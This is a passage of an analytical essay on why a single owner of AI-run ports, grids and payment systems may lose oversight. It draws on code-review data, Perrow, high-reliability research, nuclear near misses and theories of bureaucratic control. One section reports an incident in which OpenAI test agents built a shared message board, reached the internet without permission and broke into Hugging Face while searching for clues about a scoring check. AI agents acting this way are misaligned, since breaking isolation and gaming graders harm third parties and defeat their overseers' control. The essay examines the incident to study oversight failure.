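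Human review fell most sharply for 42 accounts that use automation to submit changes in bulk, each of which merged at least 300 changes in a single quarter. People reviewed about half of these accounts' changes in early 2024 and only 20% in June 2026. In projects active throughout the study, however, the rate was about 40%. The study selected these accounts by how much they submitted and did not check how much of it AI had written.

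Comments are also an imperfect measure of attention. A reviewer may read a change closely and find nothing to say, and some of the lines were in program-generated files that nobody would read anyway. Visible AI use can't explain the whole decline either. By October 2025, when only about 3% of changes had traces of AI, comments on changes without those traces had already fallen to 72% of the earlier rate. Some developers use AI without leaving a trace, so the true share of changes made with AI was higher, but the study has no figures for the eighteen months in between. Open-source projects may also differ from the private work of the big AI companies.

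Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote in a statement quoted by Bodkin and colleagues, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". They also quote a pseudonymous OpenAI researcher, roon, who thinks that "even 1-1.5 generations ago people were reading the code". In remarks published by Anthropic, one of its employees said of days when everything breaks, "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore." Nobody has shown how typical these remarks are.

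Anthropic also reports that human code review has become a bottleneck. This is partly good news for an owner, because some work must still be waiting for people to review it. If reviewers approved everything without reading it, the bottleneck would disappear and the production figures would look better. An owner with no rivals could accept the delay and keep the reviews.

### Which limit comes first

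Difficulty does not yet seem to be the main limit on human review of code. Many of Anthropic's staff believe that Claude's code is now roughly as good as human code, judged partly by whether another engineer can understand it and build on it. Bodkin and colleagues argue that the amount of AI output threatens to overwhelm human oversight long before any of it is too hard for an expert to understand. Their data cannot settle this, because nobody tested whether the reviewers understood what they read. But their argument fits the companies' reports that people who could read the code have stopped because there is too much of it.

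What happens inside an AI model is already too difficult for people to understand fully, however slowly the model runs. Bodkin and colleagues propose that auditors question developers about their work, but they excuse developers from explaining the model's inner workings.

In share trading and on power grids, the first limit on human oversight is reaction time. Machines there have acted faster than people for decades, and owners manage with automatic brakes. Most of what the owner's systems do, such as planning shipments or setting the rules for payments, leaves time to respond, and the first limit will probably be the volume of changes people have to read. Volume is also the limit that money and patience can ease most. The owner can hire more readers, or slow the systems until the existing staff can read every change, even if that means making only a tenth as many.

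Putting off the reading makes it harder. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes at Anthropic that cut one kind of error by a factor of a thousand, and the engineer in charge estimated that the same work would have taken a person four years. If each fix took half an hour to check, one person could check them all in ten weeks. That is far less than four years, but by the end there might be several thousand more fixes to check. Anthropic notes that people struggle to hold so much unfamiliar material in their heads at once. Code that was easy to read on the day Claude wrote it can be very difficult a year later for someone who has to read all of it together.

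### What samples and tests miss

Nobody reads everything, even in organisations that work well. Financial auditors check a sample of transactions, and programmers run automatic tests on each change. An owner might reasonably rely on samples and tests too, and not worry about what goes unread.

Sampling works well for faults that are common and independent of one another. If a fraction *p* of decisions are wrong, the chance that *n* random checks all miss the fault is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. When one decision in twenty is wrong, 59 checks give a 95% chance of finding at least one. Anthropic's monitor blocked one decision in 47,000, and a 95% chance of finding a fault that rare requires about 141,000 checks. At a minute each, they would take one person more than a year of full-time work. The owner can tolerate a rare late delivery, but a single bad payment might empty the treasury.

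Some faults would not show up even in a very large sample. Power Peg sat unused on Knight's servers for nine years. A sample of Knight's trades on 31 July would have included no Power Peg orders, because the new programme that set it off began the next day. An inspector who checked one server at random would have had a one in eight chance of finding the one where the code was missing. A sample can also miss a fault that arises from several decisions together, as in the sequence that began with the delayed freighter.

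Automatic tests can run on every item, including the rare ones, but they catch only the faults somebody thought to specify. A year before its losses, Knight's compliance department had reviewed the firm's controls and largely confirmed that they worked as intended. Nobody had asked what would happen if the router went wrong. In October 2011 Knight had also lost nearly $7.5 million when one of its trading desks used test data by mistake after a weekend exercise. It changed that system and added an item to a checklist, but the SEC found that it did not consider whether its other systems could send mistaken orders. Automated review by an AI model can look for faults that nobody specified. Anthropic calculated that such a review of every change would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its claude.ai service. That is impressive, because good engineers had missed those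 bugs, but the review would still have missed most of the bugs that led to incidents.

The owner might do better to read a system's rules instead of its individual decisions, since there are usually far fewer rules. At Knight, the 4 million trades came from one faulty installation on eight servers, and a person could have checked all eight before the market opened. This approach does not help with a modern AI model, which has no written rules to read. Ordinary software does have written rules, but reviewers on GitHub are struggling to keep up with the changes to them.

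## Why do complex systems surprise even the people who own them?

Even if the owner's reviewers kept up and somebody understood every rule in the ports' software, the ports could still do something nobody expected. Each rule describes what one part does, but trouble can come from an interaction between two parts that nobody had thought of together. The sociologist Charles Perrow builds his theory of accidents on this idea in *Accidents, Normal*, an encyclopedia entry that summarizes and updates his book *Normal Accidents* (1984).

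Every part of a system that people build and run can fail, including the equipment, the procedures and the operators. Engineers therefore add alarms, reserves and spare equipment. But occasionally two or more small failures combine in a way that designers didn't anticipate and training didn't cover. The combination gets past the safeguards and baffles the operators.

Perrow thought that two properties make a system prone to this. Interactive complexity means that the parts can affect one another in ways that nobody planned and nobody can see at the time. It tends to arise where one component serves several others, where unrelated parts sit close together, and where operators have to infer what is happening from indirect readings. A chemical plant that uses waste heat from one stage to warm another is complex in this sense. A system without such links is linear. Tight coupling means that one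 event quickly forces the next. The steps have a fixed order, nobody can delay them, and there are no substitutes except those the designers provided. Perrow arranged systems on a chart with these two properties as its sides:

| | Linear interactions | Complex interactions |
|---|---|---|
| Tight coupling | A dam. If it fails, nobody can contain the failure, but the cause is easy to understand. | A nuclear power plant. Failures combine in unexpected ways and spread before anyone understands them. |
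| Loose coupling | An assembly line. A fault in the middle does not combine with a fault near the end, and the line can wait. | A university. Surprises are common, but somebody can replace an absent teacher or reverse a bad decision. |

The theory covers systems with both properties, such as the nuclear plant. Perrow also names marine transport and banking, so the owner's ports and payment system probably qualify too. He calls the resulting accidents "normal" because the system can never fully rule them out, not because they are frequent. In the book he compares them to death, which is normal although each of us dies only once. If he is right, better training and more backups cannot remove the risk. He concludes that people should abandon, shrink or completely redesign the systems that could cause the worst catastrophes.

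Designers cannot check every combination of parts in advance. A system with *n* parts has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 possible pairs, so 10 parts make 45 pairs, 100 make 4,950 and 1,000 make 499,500. The number of larger groups grows even faster, and 100 parts make about 3.9 million groups of four. Most of these combinations are harmless or impossible. On an assembly line with 100 stations, where each station passes work only to the next, just 99 links matter. The formula gives an upper limit on how many pairs can interact. Good designers stay far below that limit by keeping parts separate, but in a complex system nobody has a reliable list of which parts really are separate.

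### Three Mile Island as the operators saw it

Perrow developed the theory after an accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Just after 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, the pumps that fed water to the plant's steam generators stopped. That water normally carried heat away from the reactor, so pressure in the reactor's own cooling system rose. As designed, a relief valve opened to let off steam and the reactor shut itself down. The valve should have closed thirteen seconds into the accident, but it stuck open, and cooling water began to escape through it.

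In the control room, the light for the valve went out, and the operators concluded that the valve had shut. According to the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, the light showed only that the valve had received the signal to close.

The operators judged how much cooling water they had by the level in a tank called the pressurizer, and that level was rising. They had been trained never to let the system fill completely, because the pressure would then be hard to control. Two emergency pumps came on automatically and began adding about 1,000 gallons a minute. Within a few minutes, an operator shut one down and cut the other to less than 100 gallons a minute, which would have been the right response if the system had contained too much water.

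The system was in fact running short of water. As the pressure fell, water in the reactor began to boil, and the steam pushed water up into the pressurizer. The pressurizer's gauge correctly showed the level rising, but a rising level no longer meant the reactor had plenty of water. No instrument showed directly that the water was boiling.

Other readings pointed to the leak, but they could be explained in other ways. The drain pipe below the relief valve was hot, but it had run hot for some time because a valve was leaking slightly. Someone had left two other valves closed, which kept emergency water out of the steam generators for eight minutes. This did little damage but gave the operators another puzzle. More than 100 alarms went off in the first few minutes, and nothing separated the important ones from the rest. A senior engineer who arrived at 4:45 had never seen the water level so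 high while the pressure was so low.

The relief valve stayed open for two hours and 22 minutes, until somebody closed a backup valve. Perrow credits the idea to someone who had just arrived, though the operators' testimony conflicts on this. More than half of the core melted. Perrow counts four failures behind the accident. Three had happened before, and the fourth was in a newly installed safety device. The operators could easily have handled any one of them on its own.

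Another crew had already faced nearly the same situation. In September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators turned off the emergency cooling, as the operators at Three Mile Island later did. Mike Derivan, the shift supervisor at Davis-Besse, later defended the Three Mile Island crew in *TMI Operators Took Actions They Were Trained to Take*. An engineer at the company that supplied both plants warned that the same mistake could lead to a very serious accident and urged the company to send operators clear instructions. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island found that he wrote this 13 months before the accident, and that no new instructions followed.

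The ignored warning makes the accident harder to classify. The commission called an accident like this one "eventually inevitable" given the poor training, confusing procedures, badly designed control room and forgotten lessons, all of which an owner could fix. Perrow agrees that the company had not tried very hard to prevent accidents, but he thinks one would have happened eventually even if it had. We can't tell from one accident at a badly run plant whether the commission or Perrow is right.

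Perrow attributes Bhopal, Chernobyl, the *Challenger* explosion and the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill to large, avoidable human mistakes, so he does not count them as true system accidents. Ordinary failures of single components are also far more common than the accidents his theory describes.

Perrow's theory still applies to an owner without rivals, because it does not depend on competition. He thinks competition makes accidents more likely, since it pushes companies to run their plants hotter and faster and to give dangerous work to poorly trained contractors. But the purest kind of system accident happens without pressure to produce more and without anyone doing anything seriously wrong. Removing the rivals should therefore make accidents rarer but not eliminate this kind.

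### Who should give the orders?

Perrow thought that a single undisputed authority, such as an owner, meets only half of a dangerous system's needs. In a tightly coupled system, events move fast and only the people at the top can see the state of the whole, so decisions should come from the centre and everyone should carry them out at once. In a complex system, small failures combine in ways that only the people nearest to them can make sense of, so those people need the freedom to act on what they see. A system that is both tightly coupled and complex needs central control and local freedom at the same time, and Perrow doubted that any organisation could provide both.

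Suppose a power station fails, and the control centre orders every region to cut demand within seconds. An engineer in the north knows that the order will switch off a pump that cools the region's last working transformer. If engineers may refuse such orders, the centre cannot count on getting the cut it needs, and the whole grid may go down. If they must obey, the only person who understands the danger cannot stop the north from losing its transformer.

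The owner's undisputed authority guarantees obedience, but it does not help the owner find out about the pump. The owner can order the engineers to use their own judgement, but then loses the quick, uniform response that central control was meant to provide. Perrow found that risky organisations usually erred towards centralisation, because designers and managers prefer it. An owner whom nobody can contradict seems especially likely to make that mistake. Perrow saw no clear way out except a massive redesign that would make the system less efficient.

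Automation doesn't solve the problem for the owner. An AI system might monitor every pump and still act within a second, which no human organisation can do. But the owner would then lack both the central view and the local knowledge, which only the system would have.

### Organisations that rarely fail

Other researchers thought Perrow was too pessimistic. In the 1980s Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and their colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, studied organisations that ran hazardous systems with very few serious accidents. These included US Navy aircraft carriers, where jets land about a minute apart on a short deck crowded with fuel and weapons. Much of the crew is young and leaves within a few years.

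An aircraft carrier has a strict hierarchy, but the researchers found that when the deck was busy, decisions moved to whoever knew most about the problem, whatever their rank. Any sailor who saw a danger on the deck had the authority and the duty to halt flight operations without asking permission. Similarly, when an air traffic controller had too many aircraft to handle, colleagues gathered round to help watch for trouble without waiting for an order.

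The psychologist Karl Weick used observations like these to answer Perrow's dilemma. An organisation can centralise its values and assumptions through shared training and stories, then leave decisions to the people on the spot. Its leaders can trust these people because they will probably decide as the leaders would have. *High reliability organizations* (2019) lists this school of thought's main conditions for success: spare channels for communication and decisions, authority for the people closest to the danger, a strong safety culture, constant training, and learning from accidents and near misses.

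The examples may be easier cases than they look. An aircraft carrier can suspend flights for a few minutes. If a sailor calls a halt, a pilot about to land can circle and try again, but a power grid cannot pause and retry in this way. Perrow makes a similar point about air traffic control, which became less tightly coupled once it was feasible to use narrow air lanes and rules for keeping aircraft apart. He credits good organisation with only part of air traffic control's safety.

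The carriers do show that strict command and local discretion can exist together, so the owner could give every engineer the right to stop the grid's software. But the sailors practised every day and could recognise a danger on the deck by sight. The right to stop the software would be less useful to an engineer who could not tell whether its decision was dangerous or just unusual.

### A test on nuclear weapons

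The political scientist Scott Sagan tested the two theories against the history of US nuclear forces in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). These forces resembled the owner's country in that authority ran through a single chain of command, in this case to the president, and nobody inside the country could contest it. They also had money, discipline and strong reasons to avoid an accident, which made them a favorable case for high-reliability theory.

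One of Sagan's cases took place on 25 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis. Around midnight, a guard at an air base in Duluth, Minnesota, mistook a bear climbing the fence for an intruder, shot at it and raised the sabotage alarm, which also sounded at other bases in the region. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, a wiring mistake instead set off the alarm that meant a Soviet attack had begun. The pilots believed it and started their engines, as Sagan told Racket in *The Duluth, Minnesota, Bear That Could've Started Nuclear War*. A commander telephoned Duluth to check. In NTI's account, *When a Bear Almost Set off WWIII*, the planes carried nuclear weapons, and an officer had to drive onto the runway to block them.

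The faulty wiring had done no harm until an alarm signal passed through it, and a false report of a saboteur would normally have been a small nuisance. They became dangerous when they combined during a crisis, through a warning system the Air Force had installed to make its bases safer.

Backups can fail in a similar way. The Nuclear Age Peace Foundation describes an incident on 24 November 1961, when the headquarters of the US bomber force lost all contact with the air defence command and its early warning radars. The links used several supposedly independent routes, so the only explanations seemed to be an enemy attack or an almost impossible coincidence. Bomber crews across the United States started their engines and waited for orders. The crew of a bomber already flying near one of the radars made radio contact and confirmed that there was no attack. The routes all ran through one relay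 station in Colorado, where a motor had overheated.

Sagan argues in *Limits of safety*, a conference abstract, that adding safety devices to a very complex organisation often creates hidden ways for several safeguards to fail from the same cause. Two backup routes cut the risk sharply only if they are independent. If each fails on one day in a thousand, independent routes should fail together on one day in a million, but routes that depend on the same motor fail together whenever it does. Officers who believed the one-in-a-million figure had good reason to suspect an attack when both routes failed.

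Sagan also found that groups within the nuclear forces protected their own interests, which limited what anyone learned from accidents. Units could want to avoid blame or protect their budgets even though nobody contested the president's authority. An owner without rivals would have the same problem with any human staff.

According to Perrow, Sagan concluded that high-reliability theory explained the record less well than normal accident theory did. A defender of high-reliability theory would reply that no accidental nuclear war has happened. At Volk Field, a person on the spot doubted the alarm and made a telephone call, as high-reliability theorists recommend. Both sides can cite that call as evidence, but it does not show whether the next commander would have made it.

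A record without disasters is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. *A Limit to Safety* (2023), published by the United Nations' disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), rejects the argument that nuclear weapons are unlikely to devastate a city because none has done so since 1945. Such a record can be luck. If the risk were 3.8% each year, independent of other years, there would still be about a one in twenty chance of 78 years without a disaster. The owner of the grid would have much less evidence. Even if the risk of a national collapse were 25% a year, there would be about a one in eighteen chance of getting through the first ten years without one.

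### Can anyone measure complexity?

The dispute is hard to settle because there is no agreed way to place a system on Perrow's chart. He lists features but gives no scale. Anyone scoring the payment system would have to decide whether to count its parts, its connections or the surprises it has caused. If people call a system complex because it surprised its operators, no accident can count against Perrow's theory. High-reliability theory has a similar weakness, because an aircraft carrier's safety could mean that good organisation overcomes complexity and tight coupling, or that the carrier was never very tightly coupled.

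In reply, Perrow cited a study by Wolf and Berniker, who devised measures of both properties for petroleum and chemical plants. He judged that their results supported the theory and even extended it. The study answers the charge that nobody could ever test the theory, but only for one industry. Its measures are little help in assessing a payment system run by AI.

Perrow also became less pessimistic about large networks. Engineers had feared that computers all over the world would fail on 1 January 2000, because many stored only the last two digits of the year. Extensive repairs prevented most of the trouble. Some cash machines, power plants and traffic lights failed, but these failures stayed isolated. Perrow took this as evidence that the world was less tightly coupled than he and others had thought. He suggested that his theory suits a single hard-wired system, such as a chemical plant,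 and that people can often work around a failure when the links between systems are looser.

*Normal Accidents* may therefore apply to the owner's grid but not to the country as a whole. The ports, the grid and the payment system could each have accidents without collapsing together. That depends on keeping them separate, but a single owner has more power than anyone to connect them, and would probably save money with each connection. In the invented freighter case, a delay at the port affected the country's food supply only because the payment system reacted to the price of power.

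Some engineers think Perrow was too gloomy about single systems as well. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability* accepts that he recognised real difficulties but calls him "unnecessarily pessimistic" about dealing with them. Perrow himself concedes that almost all systems that began as complex and tightly coupled later became less complex or less tightly coupled, so the accidents he describes are inevitable only while a system's design stays the same.

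### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents belonging to OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, broke into the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had been testing how well its models could exploit security flaws. It had chosen the tasks, controlled the models and could stop any test, and it had meant the agents to work in isolation. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the incident for METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study risks from AI. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 of these agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board they had made. About 700 of them joined the attack, which began on 11 July.

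Isolated agents can't affect each other, but 1,200 agents that can all read the same board form 719,400 possible pairs. Several conditions then combined: some of the test tasks were unintentionally impossible, one of the models was unusually persistent, and the agents wrongly believed that the scoring program would check how they had found an answer. Many already had the right answer but kept looking for ways to satisfy this nonexistent check. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the attack on Hugging Face was mainly a search for clues about the scoring.

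OpenAI could have learned of the message board much earlier. The dates come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). An agent left the first message on 12 May, during a training run. In late May, an OpenAI team saw an agent using the board and noticed that agents were reaching the internet without permission. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June. Staff on call traced the alert to the message board and decided to let the test continue.

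In early July the agents' activity caused an internal service to fail, and on 5 July OpenAI opened a security incident. The repairs happened to erase the board. The leaders who handled the incident did not know the board existed or why the agents' messages mattered, so they let the tests resume, and by 8 July the agents had a new board.

Hugging Face disclosed the break-in publicly on 16 July. OpenAI's monitoring raised another alert on 19 July, and the company connected its agents to the attack on 20 July. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) adds that OpenAI found out when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so. OpenAI announced its responsibility on 21 July, nearly ten weeks after the first message. It had gone nine days without knowing that its own agents were behind the attack, even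 though the attack was public knowledge for the last four.

OpenAI had the power to stop the tests throughout, but it only began to do so on 19 July, the day of the alert. By then the attack on Hugging Face had largely died down, because many of the agents' runs had ended on 12 July. Wijk and colleagues do not know why so many ended at once. They spent six days at OpenAI and received about 1,300 extremely long records of agents' actions and reasoning. They had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents they call "often-unreliable". Their brief also excluded the earlier incidents in training and OpenAI's own investigation, so the account of what the company's staff knew, and when, comes mainly from OpenAI.

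The incident fits Perrow's theory only in part. Failures that nobody had considered together combined, but people had also missed clear warnings, which Perrow would count as avoidable. Axios quotes OpenAI's admission that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". The agents also differ from the parts Perrow had in mind, such as pumps, because they searched for connections that their owner had tried to close. In a system of such agents, a combination of failures that would rarely occur by chance may be much more likely if it helps the agents with their tasks.

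The incident shows that an owner with full authority can be taken by surprise, but because OpenAI has rivals, it doesn't show that this would happen without competition. Competition may have made OpenAI's staff less willing to interrupt the tests, though nobody has shown that it did. An owner without rivals could have stopped everything on 27 June and lost little. But on-call staff decided whether to stop, and the leaders who took over the problem eight days later did not know what one of their teams had seen in May.

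## What can one ruler know about a large organisation?

OpenAI's leaders had the authority to stop the tests but did not know what their staff had seen. Rulers have long had this problem with their officials. The German sociologist Max Weber wrote that a political master faces trained officials as a "dilettante facing the expert" in *Bureaucracy*, a chapter of the book he left unfinished when he died in 1920. He thought this was true whether the master was a parliament, a president, the people voting in referendums or an absolute hereditary monarch.

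Weber thought an absolute monarch was, if anything, in a weaker position than other rulers, because he had only his officials to inform him. A constitutional king also heard public criticism of his officials and could use it to check what they told him. When Frederick the Great of Prussia issued angry decrees to abolish serfdom, his officials ignored them as the passing ideas of an amateur.

The owner of the ports is in Frederick's position. Eliminating the owner's rivals removed the pressure to automate, but also the people with the most reason to point out problems. A rival port would advertise that it unloads ships faster, and an opposition party would find the manager of the cold-storage firm and put him on television.

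Weber added that officials widen the gap by keeping what they know secret, well beyond what diplomacy or defence requires. He did not conclude that officials therefore rule, since economies had also depended on slaves without this giving the slaves power. A bureaucracy will also work for almost anyone who takes control of it, so an invading army need only replace the senior officials. The ruler therefore has real authority, and officials will faithfully carry out many orders, but it is difficult for the ruler to find out which orders they did not carry out.

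### How much of an order survives

Frederick's officials ignored him on purpose, but well-meaning people can also distort an order. The psychologist Frederic Bartlett had participants pass a story or a drawing from one person to the next. Names and numbers rarely survived more than a few retellings, and opinions turned into their opposites, yet the participants were often satisfied that they had passed on everything important. Eighteen people redrew an owl, each working from the previous person's sketch, and the last drawing was a recognisable cat.

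In the 1960s several economists applied this idea to organisations. Gordon Tullock argued that subordinates at every level have some freedom to follow their own aims, and so dilute the orders they receive. Anthony Downs stated as a law that the control of those at the top weakens as an organisation grows. Kenneth Boulding thought that the leaders of large and authoritarian organisations were the most likely to be "operating in purely imaginary worlds".

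Williamson (1967), in *Hierarchical Control and Optimum Firm Size*, turned the idea into a formula, which van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn (2015), in *The inevitability and irreversibility of organizational uncontrollability*, restate and extend. Let *α* be the fraction of a superior's intentions that a subordinate effectively satisfies. An organisation with *n* levels has *n* − 1 links between the top and the bottom. If *α* is the same at each link, the fraction of the ruler's intention that survives is

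*A* = *α*<sup>*n* − 1</sup>

and the control loss is 1 − *A*. If each level carries out 90% of its superior's intention and there are seven levels, 0.9<sup>6</sup> leaves about 53%. Every manager in the chain has done a decent job, and nearly half of what the ruler wanted has gone.

| Share carried out at each link | 3 levels | 5 levels | 7 levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 98% | 96% | 94% |
| 90% | 81% | 66% | 53% |
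| 80% | 64% | 41% | 26% |

Flattening the organisation removes links, but it also leaves managers less time for each subordinate. If every manager has ten subordinates, seven levels are enough to reach a million front-line workers, and at 90% a link 53% of the ruler's intention survives. With a hundred subordinates each, four levels are enough, and 73% survives. But if having less time for each subordinate lowers the figure for each link to 80%, only 51% survives, about the same as with seven levels.

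Orders become less exact on their way down the hierarchy, and reports become less accurate on their way up. Williamson also noted that a chief executive who is already fully occupied can learn about a new division only by learning less about the old ones. These problems arise even if every subordinate fully shares the superior's aims.

The 90% is only an illustration, and the formula assumes that errors accumulate and nobody corrects them. Real leaders skip levels, visit the front line and repeat what matters most. Armies have more than seven levels and still usually carry out their main orders. Calvo and Wellisz (1978) showed that if employees cannot tell when their superiors are monitoring them, the height of the hierarchy sets no limit on a firm's size. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn reject this result because they think it depends on unrealistic extra assumptions.

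The paper also adds the effect of time. A superior needs information to know what to ask for. If her picture of the organisation is slightly wrong, she asks slightly wrong questions, and even honest answers make her picture a little worse. In eight of ten simulated runs, each lasting 100 decision periods, control held for a while and then collapsed suddenly, unpredictably and permanently. The paper calls an organisation uncontrollable once its head lacks the information even to diagnose what is wrong.

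The first version of their model produced no such collapse. The collapse appeared only after they assumed that messages get disproportionately more distorted as the information behind them gets worse, an assumption they base on Bartlett's experiments and later ones. They say the model does not prove anything, but it shows how the head of an organisation of honest people could lose control of it without anyone noticing when it happened.

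### When the subordinates are copies

An owner with AI subordinates could do without most of the chain. One model can run as thousands of copies, and each can receive the owner's order in its original wording, which reduces the seven levels in the formula to two. The systems can also forward a complete log instead of retelling it, so its content doesn't change along the way. They have no careers to protect, so a berthing system risks nothing by reporting that half the cranes are idle. If the systems also report truthfully, most of the loss that Tullock and Downs described should disappear.

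The last link is harder to improve, because something has to turn millions of records into a two-page summary, and the owner has to read it and understand what it implies. If this step preserves only half of what the owner intends, control is 50% even when everything below the owner works perfectly. That is slightly worse than in the seven-level organisation of people. A complete log would help only if the owner knew which part of it to read.

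The owner's orders would also still be incomplete. An order for "cheap winter electricity for the northern towns" omits the need to keep the fish frozen. Even if the systems copy the order exactly, they cannot copy a requirement the owner never thought of. They might guess it, as a good official would, but the owner would then be relying on their judgement about what the towns need.

Copies also bring a new problem, because they tend to make the same mistakes. If a thousand officials misread an order, they will misread it in different ways, and the owner may notice that one port behaves differently from the next. A thousand copies of the same model may all misread the order in the same way. The ports would then all behave alike, and the summary would look unusually consistent.

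### Knowledge that statistics leave out

Even an accurate summary leaves things out. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), the economist Friedrich Hayek argued against central economic planning on the grounds that the knowledge a planner needs never exists in one place. One shipper knows which steamers are about to sail half empty, and somebody else knows of an idle machine. To produce statistics, a central office has to lump together things that differ in location or quality, and a decision may depend on exactly those differences. Hayek concluded that planners must leave such decisions to the "man on the spot".

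The man on the spot also needs to know what is happening elsewhere, and Hayek thought he could learn enough from prices. If a tin mine closes, the price of tin rises and thousands of manufacturers use less tin. Hardly any of them know about the mine, and they don't need to.

AI could undermine half of this argument by bringing the knowledge together in one place. A system with a sensor on every crane and access to every invoice might hold most of what the shippers used to know. But the knowledge would be in the system, and the owner would still get only the statistics.

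Hayek also gives the owner some grounds for hope. He admired the price system partly because it works without anyone understanding all of it, and he approvingly quoted the philosopher Alfred North Whitehead's remark that civilisation advances by increasing the number of important things people can do without thinking about them. If millions of people can live well by a price system that nobody fully understands, perhaps an owner can do the same with an AI system.

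One weakness of the comparison is that a market has no owner. A market can work well without producing any result that a particular person wants, whereas the owner wants the northern towns to prosper. The prices Hayek described also come from many separate people who know their own business, while in the owner's country AI systems set the prices. When the grid raised the evening price of power to protect its old transformers, the payment system recorded only that a cold-storage firm could not pay its bill. The price conveyed that power was scarce but not why, which is what Hayek liked about prices.

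### A forest that officials could count

A ruler who cannot understand an organisation may try to change it until they can. In *Seeing Like a State* (1998), the political scientist James C. Scott uses the word legibility for how far people have simplified and recorded a society so that those at the top can understand it. His first chapter begins with an early version of the owner's morning summary, a yearly report that the Marquis de Vauban proposed to Louis XIV of France. It would have told the king how many subjects he had in each region, and how rich or poor they were.

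Scott's main example is German forestry. In the late eighteenth century, officials in Prussia and Saxony wanted to know how much timber, and therefore revenue, their forests would yield. A natural forest was hard to count because its trees varied in kind and age. It also supplied much more than timber. One old list of the elm's uses includes winter feed for cattle and a treatment for wounds. But in their tables, the officials recorded trees only as volumes of lumber or firewood.

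Foresters first drew up tables of how much wood a standard tree of each size contained. Then they made the forest match the tables by clearing the undergrowth and planting a single species, often Norway spruce, in straight rows of trees of the same age. They could then estimate the yield of a whole stand from a few trees, and workers with little training could follow written instructions for felling it.

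The first generation of spruce grew extremely well because it was using up soil that the old forest had built. Clearing that forest had destroyed the fungi, insects, animals and mixture of plants that kept the soil fertile, and later generations produced 20 to 30% less timber. *Seeing Like a State Means Missing What Matters*, a set of notes on the book, dates the drop to the second planting. Foresters later tried to replace some of what was missing by adding nesting boxes for birds and colonies of ants.

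Bainbridge had seen something similar in automated plants whose operators still had the skills they had learned under manual control. In both cases the early results were good because the new system depended on what the old one had left behind, and nobody had measured how much of it was being used up.

The owner can either run the system without understanding it, or simplify it until people can understand it and lose part of what it did. In the ports, simplifying could mean forbidding any berthing rule that a harbour master cannot explain, much as Bainbridge proposed, and accepting longer queues. As with Scott's forest, the owner may also lose things they never thought to list, and those losses may take decades to appear.

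Not every simplification causes such losses. The standard shipping container made cargo much easier to record and ports far faster. An owner with few aims might also lose little. A ruler who wants only timber revenue may not care that villagers have lost their winter cattle feed. The choice is hardest for an owner who cares about many things, or who depends on something without knowing it.

An owner who leaves the system alone and simplifies only the report may not escape the choice, because a simple measure can change what it measures. Scott recounts that the French state once taxed houses by the number of their doors and windows, because counting openings was easier than measuring rooms. Peasants responded by building houses with fewer openings, and their health suffered for generations. If the owner uses the forty lines in the morning summary to decide which AI systems to keep or replace,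 the results in those lines will probably improve, but it is unclear what will happen to everything else.

### What people do not tell a ruler

Subjects can flatter their ruler, which makes it hard for him to know what they think. Wintrobe (1998), in *The Dictator's Dilemma*, gives the example of the Roman emperor Nero, who was proudest of his lyre playing. Greek cities that held music contests began sending him every prize, and he decided that only the Greeks really listened to music. Wintrobe argues that a dictator can command applause but cannot use force or money to find out whether people mean it. As people grow more afraid of him, they tell him less, which gives him more reason to fear them.

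Gehlbach, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Is There Really a Dictator's Dilemma?*, express this as a model. Suppose the chance that a ruler is popular is *p*. A popular ruler always sees public support. An unpopular ruler also sees it with probability *q*, which rises as the regime becomes more repressive. After seeing support, the ruler can work out that the chance of being popular is

*p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*q*)

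If a ruler starts with a 40% chance of being popular, a cheering crowd raises that to 87% in a mild regime where *q* is 0.1, but only to 43% in a harsh one where *q* is 0.9. Nicolae Ceaușescu, the Communist leader of Romania, had drawn cheering crowds for years. When he appeared on a balcony in Bucharest in December 1989, the crowd jeered. He was visibly shocked, and he was dead within four days.

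However, repression does not always make a ruler less secure. Gehlbach and colleagues point out that repression also makes it easier to send in the security forces, so a very repressive ruler can do so whether or not there is a real threat. Rulers in moderately repressive regimes are more likely to gamble that public support is genuine. Elections that the ruler manages but does not entirely fix can also reveal some discontent safely.

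None of this would help the owner much. The owner is already secure and wants to know whether the ports and the grid are serving the right purposes, which guards cannot find out. AI systems need not fear the owner, but the people still working for the owner might, even if the owner is kind, because an owner without rivals is their only possible employer. A harbour master who thought the berthing system was making a mistake would have to say so to the person who chose it, and would have nowhere else to work if the conversation went badly.

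### Ruling without knowing the details

Rulers have run empires, ministries and large companies for centuries while knowing almost nothing about what any particular office did on a given day. They kept control in other ways, some of which worked well enough.

Rulers controlled expert officials partly through the power of appointment. Weber thought that a monarch with a modern bureaucracy was in a much stronger position than a feudal king, because there were always ambitious people waiting for a troublesome official's job. This worked best with officials who had no private fortune and depended on their posts. Rulers also set experts to check one another. Early modern princes governed through councils where specialists submitted written opinions and the other members argued with them before the prince decided. The prince might learn a good deal from the disagreement even if he fully understood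 none of the opinions. Weber observed that such councils fell out of use when governments came to need quick decisions, and the same need could make them hard to use with AI systems.

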